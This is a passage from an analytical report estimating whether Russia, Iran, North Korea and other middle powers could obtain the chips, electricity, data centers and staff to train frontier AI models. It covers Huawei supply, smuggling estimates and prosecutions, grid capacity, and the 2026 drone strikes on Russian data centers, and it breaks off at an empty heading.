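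Memory is the main bottleneck. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 510,000 will depend on smuggled memory or stocks Chinese companies built up before the US restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects those stocks to run out this year. The remaining 750,000 use slower memory and suit one stage of inference, so they would be more useful to a state running downloaded models than to one training its own.

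Training on Huawei's chips is also difficult because the software is immature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the two companies could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives some idea of what a buyer would get. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks the site with satellite images that show when cooling fans are running and cars are parked outside. Since August 2026, Horinger has had computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips, some 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The world's largest AI data center was the size of Horinger in August 2024. In theory, Horinger could repeat Grok 4's training in nine and a half months, slightly longer than the longest training run worth doing.

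Horinger cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with the $30,000–50,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski assume for a frontier cluster. It also needs 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about three times the world average implied by The Decoder's figures. A state with cheap electricity could tolerate the higher power use, so getting the chips is the harder problem.

By the earlier figures, matching Grok 4 a year late would take a cluster of 85,000 H100s if the necessary computing falls by a factor of three. That would use about a tenth of the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026. Beijing could supply them only by taking chips from its own companies. ByteDance alone has ordered $5.6 billion worth, and Alibaba and Tencent are also waiting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. The November rule will probably lengthen the queue,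 because about a fifth of China's computing power comes from chips rented abroad, by ChinaTalk's estimate.

Supply should improve later in the decade. In an optimistic calculation, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least thirteen times its 2026 output. China could then supply a few friendly states without giving up much of its own supply, though frontier AI will also have advanced.

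### Making chips at home

Russia's most advanced plan for domestic chipmaking is to reach 65 nanometers by 2030, which Tom's Hardware describes as roughly 25 years behind the leading edge. Element, the country's largest electronics producer, makes chips for defence and industry, not AI data centers.

Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, a 65-nanometer graphics chip from 2008, gives a rough idea of how chips made with that technology would perform at AI. It could perform 933 billion operations a second and drew up to 236 watts. Matching one H100 would take about 1,060 of them, which would draw 250 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 kilowatts for the H100. A modern 65-nanometer design would do better, because the GTX 280 was meant for video games and its arithmetic is more precise than AI needs. The table is based on the generous assumption that a new chip could be ten times as good on both measures. A much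 larger improvement is unlikely, because the H100 has 57 times as many transistors as the GTX 280.

| Chip | DeepSeek-R1's training in three months | Grok 4's capability one year later, at a factor of three |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2,000 chips, 1.4 megawatts | 85,000 chips, 60 megawatts |
| New 65-nanometer design | 212,000 chips, 50 megawatts | 9 million chips, 2.1 gigawatts |
| GTX 280 | 2.1 million chips, 500 megawatts | 90 million chips, 21 gigawatts |

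These figures cover only the chips, not cooling or networks. Russia could generate 2.1 gigawatts, but it would be harder to make nine million chips exchange results quickly enough to train one model. Chips sit idle while waiting for data, and they spend more time idle as a cluster grows.

The smaller run looks feasible, but by 2030 a state would have little reason to do it with homemade chips. If the computing needed to train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 keeps falling by a factor of three a year, by January 2030 about eight H100s could train one in three months, and any government could obtain that many. Home production at 65 nanometers is therefore useful for missiles and machinery, which need a reliable supply of simple chips, but it contributes almost nothing to a frontier AI program.

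South Korea is much better placed. Samsung can fabricate advanced processors, and both Samsung and SK Hynix make the memory. But South Korean factories need ASML's machines and American tools, so the US government could slow or stop production.

### Threatening to withhold supplies

Leicht's coalition could answer an American ban on chip sales by withholding lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. Nvidia would suffer first, so it would have a strong reason to lobby the US government for the coalition. The coalition would ask only to keep buying chips, and the government might allow this if it did not expect the project to succeed.

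Such threats can work. Feith describes a US rule that would have automatically extended export restrictions to listed companies' subsidiaries. The administration shelved it after Beijing threatened to retaliate. But China has far more to retaliate with than any middle power, and Nvidia has less reason to fight for a customer while other buyers are waiting for the same chips.

The threat also has to take effect quickly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it has, and the damage would build up over years as the company failed to expand. Refusing to service the machines would hurt sooner. Losing access to Nvidia's chips would hurt a state almost at once.

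Withholding memory would do harm faster, because every new AI chip from Nvidia needs it. Chinese companies got through the first two years of the American restrictions by drawing on a stockpile of more than 10 million memory stacks. Nvidia is already so short of memory that it is reducing the specifications of next year's flagship chip, according to Epoch AI. South Korea could therefore do serious harm within months by withholding memory, and Taiwan could do more by withholding processors. But both rely on the United States for their defence, and Leicht doubts that South Korea would reliably join even a coalition.

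The Netherlands could make its threat without partners, but it would face American retaliation by itself, and ASML's machines depend on American parts. India, Russia and the Gulf states control no comparable step in making AI chips. They might restrict some raw materials, but buyers can often find other suppliers or draw on stocks. If a joint project included the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, its members would be home to the main firms at every step, and most outsiders could withhold little except some of those materials.

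## Smuggling cases set against the size of frontier clusters

A state that no one will supply can try to buy chips from smugglers. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from China, where companies have bought restricted Nvidia chips in large numbers since the United States tightened its controls in October 2023.

### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

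Every smuggled chip comes from a legitimate seller and is sold to a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both the sellers' side and the buyers' side.

The diversion estimate starts from smuggling cases alleged in court records and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undiscovered cases. A rough version of the calculation counts three quarters of the chips in the largest case (Supermicro), half of those in the next largest (Megaspeed) and all the rest, which leaves about 190,000. Subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reporting reduces that to about 150,000. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 600,000. Epoch AI's own simulation, which repeatedly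 draws random values for each uncertain quantity, gives a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of the width of that interval comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. In the rough calculation, a rate of 80 per cent gives 190,000 chips and 10 per cent gives 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes a range of 10 to 80 per cent in its main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its median of about 25 per cent partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

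For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers selling 204 to 12,000 chips each, then adds about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. The total for both years is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The combined figure of 660,000 is weighted toward the diversion estimate because court records contain specific quantities.

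Two other estimates are lower. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk added that figure to its own estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 and got 452,000, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch assumes smugglers moved more of the newest and fastest chips.

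These estimates are less independent than they seem, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for the resale part of its estimate. A single case can also change them substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, which raised it by 30 per cent.

Customs data provide a more independent check. Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade differ by $3.2 billion, which would buy 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents at the manufacturers' prices in Epoch AI's list of cases (roughly $18,000 to $25,000 each). This fits the estimates, but some of these chips may already be on the list, and countries often record re-exported goods differently for innocent reasons. Evidence of individual shipments is much scarcer. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam,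 India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth only $13.4 million in all.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases make up about nine tenths of the alleged volume, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. Prosecutors allege that the group falsified records and misled inspectors. According to Epoch AI, the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers as having reached China, though prosecutors also claim that most of the South-East Asian company's orders went there.

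One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared in court, according to Constantin (2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court has reportedly moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

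The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI therefore assumes between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips went to China. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* reports that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 and that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people. The company says its business is lawful, and IBTimes Australia's *Megaspeed International* notes that no charges against it are public.

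### From chips to training runs

An H100 running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 35 per cent of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 25 per cent, the more cautious rate used earlier for DeepSeek-R1, the total would be nearly 30 per cent lower. The table assumes that all the chips in each row work together in one cluster.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Comparison |
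|---|---|---|---|
| Average stock in a Chinese dealer's server listing, according to CNAS, if all are H100s | 1,200 | 4 × 10²⁴ | About the same as DeepSeek-R1 |
| Third-largest alleged smuggling case | 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | Roughly the scale of GPT-4 |
| All chips in the alleged Supermicro scheme | 141,000 | 4 × 10²⁶ | Slightly less than Grok 4 |
| Epoch AI's low estimate for China | 290,000 | 9 × 10²⁶ | Nearly twice Grok 4 |
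| Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | 2 × 10²⁷ | Four times Grok 4 |
| Epoch AI's high estimate | 1.6 million | 5 × 10²⁷ | Ten times Grok 4 |
| Leicht's planned coalition | 7.5 million | 2 × 10²⁸ | 45 times Grok 4 |

Even at the low estimate, the chips smuggled into China would have been enough to match the training run for Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But Leicht's budget includes 3 million Blackwell chips. At ChinaTalk's figure of about 2.5 H100s per chip, that is 7.5 million H100-equivalents, more than eleven times the computing capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

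A follower needs far fewer chips than a frontier developer. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could train a model as capable as Grok 4 about two and a half years after Grok 4's release if the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year, or about one year after if it falls by a factor of 16. These estimates cover only the final training run. If experiments used four to ten times as much computing as the final run, as the company accounts suggest, the cluster would be busy for more than a year.

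### Why the total misleads

The 660,000 chips reached many buyers in China over two years. Dealers told reporters about customers who ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and some dealers sold only a few dozen a month. A university with 50 smuggled chips can do useful research, but its chips cannot be used in a training run in another city because the links between cities would be too slow.

The largest alleged scheme moved complete servers in bulk, so scattering matters less there. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. If one large company did get most of them, it could have built a substantial cluster.

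The buyer would still need switches and cables fast enough to connect the servers. Chips from different generations are also awkward to use together, because the slower ones delay the rest unless engineers divide the work carefully.

Large clusters also break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly from hardware faults. Nvidia refuses to service smuggled systems, so their owners must find spare parts and people who can fit them. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how easily engineers from outside Nvidia can do this.

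Smuggled chips also cost more than legally bought ones. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. CNAS describes a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, 10,000 H100s would cost $500 million, less than 2 per cent of North Korea's GDP. Matching Grok 4 a year late, with a third of its training compute, would take about 55,000 H100s running for 100 days at 35 per cent of their top speed. Those chips would cost about $2.8 billion. Russia could afford that, and perhaps Iran could too, so the supply of smuggled chips probably limits both countries more than the price does.

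### What is documented for Russia, Iran and North Korea

The estimates above cover only China. For Russia, the best-documented trade is in the ordinary chips that go into weapons. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) cites a Ukrainian government agency that found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 per cent of them American. Exporters typically send such goods to a third country, such as Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, where someone re-exports them. US Senate investigators found that many also pass through Chinese smuggling networks.

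Russia's success in obtaining these parts is a poor guide to whether it could obtain AI chips. Chipmakers sell nearly a trillion chips a year, mostly cheap ones that go into cars and household appliances as well as missiles. Nvidia sells a few million AI chips a year, largely to customers it knows, and a frontier cluster needs tens of thousands of them.

The cases involving Iran and North Korea are even less informative. Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal* reports that Supermicro pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computing hardware to Iran through the United Arab Emirates. That was long before modern AI chips existed. The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026) reports that an American jury convicted Huawei in November 2026 on charges that included doing business in Iran and North Korea and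 deceiving banks and officials. That case was not about AI chips, and Huawei plans to appeal.

This thin record does not show that the three states lack smuggled AI chips. A lawyer Gerut interviewed says that American enforcement officials give top priority to cases linked to China, and that most investigations take years. A few thousand chips in Russia or Iran could easily have escaped notice.

Scaling China's total of 660,000 chips by GDP gives crude estimates of 85,000 for Russia, 12,000 for Iran and 1,000 for North Korea. The IMF's October 2025 estimates put China's GDP at about $19.4 trillion, nearly eight times Russia's. With that many chips, Russia could match Grok 4 about seven months late at a factor of three. Iran could perform a training run on the scale of GPT-4's, and North Korea would fall just short of repeating DeepSeek-R1's in 100 days.

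China's smuggled chips probably cost around $20 billion, or 0.1% of one year's GDP, and a determined government could spend a larger share. But Chinese buyers have advantages that would be hard to copy. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips under American export controls, so dealers can advertise openly, and Chinese technology companies have partners and data centers across South-East Asia. A Russian buyer could go to the same dealers, but it would be bidding against much richer customers.

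### Enforcement since 2025

In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

The American rule of that month also closes off part of the rental market to sanctioned states by limiting data centers abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries. A data center just under the limit could still do a little over half of DeepSeek-R1's training in 100 days, which is useful for research but far below the frontier.

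The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, had a budget of $191 million in 2025. Gerut reports that the administration has requested $450 million for 2027, which would double the bureau's export control staff. In the year to May 2026, the bureau announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology smuggled to China. More than half of this was a single fine on Applied Materials for selling chipmaking equipment, so the total is a poor measure of action against AI chip smuggling.

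Officials have also disagreed about how strict to be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four government agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department, which had the final say, did not, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*.

CNAS proposes requiring buyers outside the United States to prove regularly that their chips are not in China. In the usual design, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns it with a cryptographic signature. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. The same check could show that a chip sold to a Malaysian company was not in Moscow. But if a chip stops replying, investigators learn only that it may be missing. The chip keeps working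 unless the manufacturer has also built in a way to disable it.

Members of the US Congress have proposed requiring location tracking for advanced chips. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that industry leaders doubt such measures would stop the illegal trade. The measures would also do little about the chips that smugglers have already delivered.

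Sellers' checks have stopped some purchases. US authorities allege that one group tried to buy 750 servers, most containing restricted chips, for $170 million and failed because of a supplier's compliance controls. A second order, for 500 servers, also fell through. Prosecution is much slower. The alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and charges followed 29 months later. A state that received its chips early in such a scheme could finish several 100-day training runs before anyone was arrested.

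## Surveys of electricity supply and data-center construction

A state that obtains tens of thousands of chips, legally or not, still needs a site that can run them. A large AI site requires spare generating capacity, a high-voltage connection, transformers, cooling equipment, and fast fibre-optic links. Some of these take longer to obtain than the chips.

### From chips to megawatts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the processors, memory and fans in its server also draw power. Nvidia rates its eight-chip server at 10.2 kilowatts, and in an efficient building cooling and electrical losses add about a tenth. The site therefore needs about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, twice what the chip itself draws.

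Newer chips draw more power but do much more computation per kilowatt. Leicht's power budget for Blackwell chips implies about 0.73 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 kilowatts at Huawei's Horinger site. The table applies three rates, including these two, to the clusters discussed earlier.

| Task | With H100s | With Blackwell chips | With Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's training in three months | 3 MW | 1.5 MW | 4 MW |
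| Grok 4's capability one year late, at a factor of three | 120 MW | 60 MW | 180 MW |
| Grok 4's training in three months | 360 MW | 190 MW | 540 MW |
| Leicht's coalition | 10.5 GW | 5.5 GW | 16 GW |

The London think tank Chatham House argues that energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other ingredient of AI. It also argues that the Gulf's competitive edge rests on cheap fossil fuel, but having power soon is worth far more than having it cheaply. Operating costs make up only about a tenth of the yearly cost of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site, so even free electricity would save no more than that.

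### How long a site takes

In Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, the largest operating AI data center was Colossus 2, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. xAI, now part of SpaceX, bought a warehouse for it in Memphis in March 2025, so the site took about eighteen months to reach that size. The company had already fitted out a disused factory as the first Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. It used gas turbines at both sites to avoid waiting for a full grid connection.

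In late 2025, Epoch AI expected gigawatt data centers in the United States to take between one and nearly four years from the start of construction. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks that year.

In Russia, data centers wait one to two years for permission to connect to the grid, according to a consultant quoted in CNews' *Российские дата-центры для ИИ могут получить дешевое электричество в специальных энергетических зонах* (2026). A new building takes about eighteen months, its power and cooling equipment takes two to six months, and replacing a supercomputer takes up to two years because of sanctions, according to *Атаки дронов на дата-центры России усугубили дефицит мощностей* (2026). Some of this work can overlap.

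Finished Russian sites have taken longer to build. The internet company Yandex began building in Kaluga in 2022, opened the first phase in December 2023 and had a 49-megawatt grid connection by October 2024, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, agreed in December 2020 to build a center at Balakovo on the Volga with a peak load of 82 megawatts. Colossus 2 is more than eleven times as large as the Balakovo center. Sberbank planned to open the site in early 2027, and only part was in use by October 2026, according to Kommersant's *Беспилотники добрались до серверов* (2026).

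A government that wanted to build a data center quickly could take over a factory that already has enough power. Smelting a tonne of aluminium uses about 14 megawatt-hours, so the Siberian smelter at Bratsk, which makes about a million tonnes a year, draws about 1.6 gigawatts. Closing it would free enough electricity to run more than a million H100s. The government would bear the cost of lost exports and laid-off workers, but it would not have to wait for a power station to be built.

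### What satellites and permits can measure

Analysts estimate a site's power mainly from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a data center uses leaves as heat. They count the cooling units on a satellite image, measure the fans and calculate how much heat the units can remove. They also check building and air-quality permits, which often list generators and turbines, and compare successive images to date the stages of construction.

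Surveys of electricity supply and construction measure how much power a data center could use, which may be far more than it does use. Yandex designed its Kaluga site for 63 megawatts, and the grid operator reported a connection of 49 megawatts. The company has not disclosed how many servers it installed. Photographs taken from outside cannot show that number or distinguish AI chips from email servers. Analysts can count less equipment at a site with river cooling or underground halls, although its power use might still reveal it.

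Hiding a site from the public is easier than hiding it from a foreign government. The Insider reports that Yandex blurred its data centers on its own map service, but Ukrainian drones still found them.

### Which countries have the power

A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours. The next table compares each country's electricity generation in 2024 with the annual use of this site and of the 120-megawatt site that could match Grok 4 a year late. The generation figures are rounded, and North Korea's comes from South Korean estimates.

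| State | Generation, TWh | Share for 1 GW | Share for 120 MW | Spare power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | Enough for most of the day, tight on hot evenings |
| Russia | 1,200 | 0.7% | 0.1% | Surplus in some remote regions, none in Moscow |
| Saudi Arabia | 450 | 2% | 0.2% | Plenty outside the summer peak |
| Iran | 390 | 2% | 0.3% | Regular shortages and planned blackouts |
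| UAE | 170 | 5% | 0.6% | Plenty outside the summer peak |
| North Korea | 25 | 35% | 4% | Chronic shortages |

North Korea clearly has too little electricity for a gigawatt site, but that doesn't rule out a small cluster, since 10,000 H100s would need only 14 megawatts. Iran could supply a 120-megawatt site by cutting power to other users, but it already cuts power to households and factories every summer, and a training run needs steady power for months.

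The Gulf states have much more room for data centers. Their electricity demand peaks when air conditioners run hardest, which is also when data centers need the most cooling, so winter surpluses help less than they seem to. Still, Saudi Arabia's target of 2.2 gigawatts for Humain would use only about 4 per cent of the country's present generation. The UAE's planned Stargate campus would use about a quarter of national generation at its full five gigawatts, so it depends on new power plants.

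A gigawatt is a small addition to India's total electricity supply, and the difficulty is delivering it reliably to one place. The democracies in Leicht's coalition are in a similar position. He points to renewable power in Australia, Scandinavia and Iberia, nuclear power in France and Finland, and former industrial districts in Germany with strong grid connections. He does not expect a shortage of generation to delay the coalition at first if it spreads its chips among these locations.

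### Russia's surplus in the wrong places

Russia's electricity shortage is mostly around Moscow, where about three quarters of the country's data centers are. Grid companies there have begun refusing new ones. The next power plants are due between 2027 and 2030 and new high-voltage lines between 2030 and 2032, according to CNews' *В Москве кончилось электричество для новых ЦОДов. Остатки забронированы крупными игроками* (2026). In a survey of 1,200 people in the industry, 64 per cent had run short of power in the past year while building or expanding, and a third had postponed an opening, according to Kommersant's *Почти две трети участников рынка ЦОД в России столкнулись с нехваткой мощностей*.

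These companies mostly want to be near their customers. Training does not need to be, since nobody is waiting for an answer, so it could go to a region with surplus power. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja na usługach Kremla. Tani prąd jak tani gaz* (2026) reports that Kirill Dmitriev, head of Russia's sovereign investment fund, has offered foreign data centers electricity at two to three cents per kilowatt-hour. He was making a sales pitch, and the newspaper doubts that Russia can pay for the 88.5 gigawatts of new generation it plans by 2042. But a government short of electricity for its own chips would probably not seek foreign tenants.

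Russia's data centers and cryptocurrency mines together had 5.38 gigawatts of capacity by the end of September 2026, according to *В России стремительно растут мощности ЦОД* (2026). Kommersant's *Нейросетевое питание* cites an industry association's estimate that AI equipment draws only 150–200 megawatts of that. The association's president expects 400–500 megawatts by 2030 and thinks converted mining sites could supply it. These sites would need new cooling, because AI racks need up to ten times the power of ordinary ones, but they already have power lines. Russia could therefore run a follower's cluster today if it had the chips.

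### The strikes of October 2026

Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centers in four days. They shut down a 12-megawatt site at Sasovo and a 40-megawatt site near Vladimir and disabled part of the Kaluga site, according to Kommersant's *В наших стойках выбыло* (2026). Drones struck Sberbank's unfinished site at Balakovo on 14 October, but Sberbank said its systems kept running. Drones later struck a data center belonging to the social network VKontakte. Ukraine was apparently retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centers in September.

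The three Yandex sites accounted for about 11 per cent of Russia's data-center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Their combined 115 megawatts is close to that share if the total covers only commercial data centers (about one gigawatt). Kommersant's total of 1.8 gigawatts also includes company and government sites, and would make the share about 6 per cent. Either way, the loss worsened the market's existing shortage of 150–200 megawatts.

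The Moscow Times reports that full repairs could take up to six months. Kommersant gives the same figure for the delivery of replacement equipment alone. Most experts consulted for Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) expected repairs to take months, if not years. Yandex restored most services much sooner. By 10 November it had recovered 97 per cent of its cloud customers' data and given up the rest as lost, according to Nakanune.RU's *"Яндекс" признал потерю почти 3% данных в Cloud из-за атак на дата-центры* (2026).

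One of Kommersant's sources says Yandex's three supercomputers made up 73 per cent of Russia's supercomputing capacity. Yandex cooled its servers with outdoor air to save electricity, but after the strikes the air carried in soot, which caused short circuits. Cleaning the servers could take half a year and replacing the Nvidia A100 chips could take years, according to an investigation by the Russian outlet T-invariant, summarised in UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026).

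"Years" is probably too pessimistic. The three machines Yandex presented in 2021 had fewer than 3,800 A100s in total, equivalent to about 1,200 H100s. That is no more than the average stock in the Chinese dealers' listings that CNAS examined. At smugglers' prices, the chips would cost about $60 million. The estimate for restoring the computing infrastructure is hundreds of billions of roubles, or well over $2 billion, so it must either cover much more than these chips or be badly inflated.

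The 73 per cent is misleading too. The three machines would draw less than 4 megawatts, a small fraction of the 150–200 megawatts that AI equipment in Russia supposedly uses. Unless that estimate is far too high, most of the country's AI chips are in clusters that aren't on any public list, and the strikes may have missed them.

A state acting alone has fewer ways to protect its data centers. Ukraine keeps copies of critical data in allied countries, while Russian rules require companies to store data in Russia. Russia also has too much territory for its air defenses to cover. The state telecoms company Rostelecom is working on underground data centers, and the governor of the Kuzbass coal region has offered disused mines. Burying a site protects the servers, but the transformers and cooling equipment they need to run usually stay on the surface.

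### The Gulf after the war with Iran

When war broke out in early 2026 between Iran and the United States and Israel, missiles hit several of Amazon's data centers in Bahrain and the UAE and interrupted services in the region, according to TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026). Iranian media later said the strikes were deliberate and meant to establish how the sites supported enemy military and intelligence work. These were commercial cloud sites, so a national AI laboratory with military uses could be at least as likely a target.

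The war also threatened the Gulf states' funding for AI, which comes largely from oil and gas revenue, because much of what they export passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis there probably would not derail the worldwide expansion of computing, but could slow data-center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The danger has not passed; The New York Times reported in October that the American and Israeli militaries had drawn up plans for renewed strikes on Iran.

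The Gulf states still have the electricity, land and savings, but insurers and lenders have a recent example to factor into their rates. The UAE has much less territory to defend than Russia and plans to put a large part of its computing on a single campus, well within range of Iranian missiles.

### Training across several sites

If a training run were divided among smaller sites, each site would need a smaller grid connection and an attacker would have to hit several targets. But communication between the sites would be difficult, because in ordinary training each group of chips works on different data, and all the groups combine their corrections to the weights after every step.

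DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion weights, and each training step took about 20 seconds on some 2,000 chips. At two bytes per weight, two sites splitting the training would have to send each other nearly 11 terabits at every step. Puzyrevskiy's *Infrastructure updates* reports a link of up to 25.6 terabits a second between Yandex's two neighbouring sites near Vladimir. At that speed the exchange would take less than half a second, or about 2 per cent of the training time. On 85,000 chips, however, the step itself would take only half a second, so the exchange would nearly double it unless engineers made the steps larger or overlapped the exchange with computation. Over a 100-gigabit link between distant cities, even 2,000 chips would spend more than four fifths of their time waiting for data.

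Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method (2023) avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. In DeepMind's tests on small models, eight groups that combined results every 500 steps performed as well as groups that did so at every step. On that schedule, the sites would lose only about 1 per cent of their time to transfers over the 100-gigabit link.

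Training a single model across distant sites has worked, though on a small scale. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on chips spread over three continents. The chips were computing 83 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent when all were in the United States. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a sixtieth of DeepSeek-R1's. In April 2026 DeepMind reported training a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, with results close to those of ordinary training. Nobody has publicly shown that such slow links are enough for a frontier model.

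Google, which has its own fibre, said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers. In 2025, Epoch AI concluded from a worked design that a 10-gigawatt training run across about two dozen sites was feasible, and that the network would cost little compared with the data centers. A state that owns its sites and the cables between them could follow this approach, but it would need engineers who can keep such a system running, and Google has published little about how its engineers do this.

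Three 40-megawatt sites could replace one 120-megawatt site for a follower. Russia already has 40-megawatt sites, and if drones destroyed one of the three, the other two could continue training with a method like DiLoCo. Yandex, however, had practised for the loss of one data center and lost three in four days.

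## Surveys of researchers and training data

A state with chips and a site to run them also needs training data and people who have trained large models. The best figures on staff come from company accounts, and figures on researchers come mostly from conference papers.

### Staff and pay

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to two unnamed sources cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Both companies employ many people to sell products and support customers, and a state laboratory would need fewer of them. Leicht's coalition would have about 3,150 staff in total.

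OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). That is about $3.1 million each. Leicht's allowance of $3.3 million a year for each member of technical staff seemed high beside older salaries but now looks realistic. However, a small foreign office may employ unusually senior people, and the cost of share awards depends on the company's valuation.

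Leicht puts a founding group of about seven above the technical staff and senior researchers, and these founders would share $2.5 billion. He adds at least $10 billion to compensate recruits for the shares they would forfeit by leaving their current employers. This is probably too little. Anthropic's unvested options, which employees normally lose if they leave, were worth about $48 billion at the end of June 2026. That averages $9 million per employee, compared with Leicht's $3.2 million per recruit. The prospectus does not show who holds the options, but the earliest and most experienced employees probably hold the most.

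Even without a correction, Leicht's staff budget of $65 billion is larger than the liquid part of Russia's National Wealth Fund.

### Why experience counts for more than degrees

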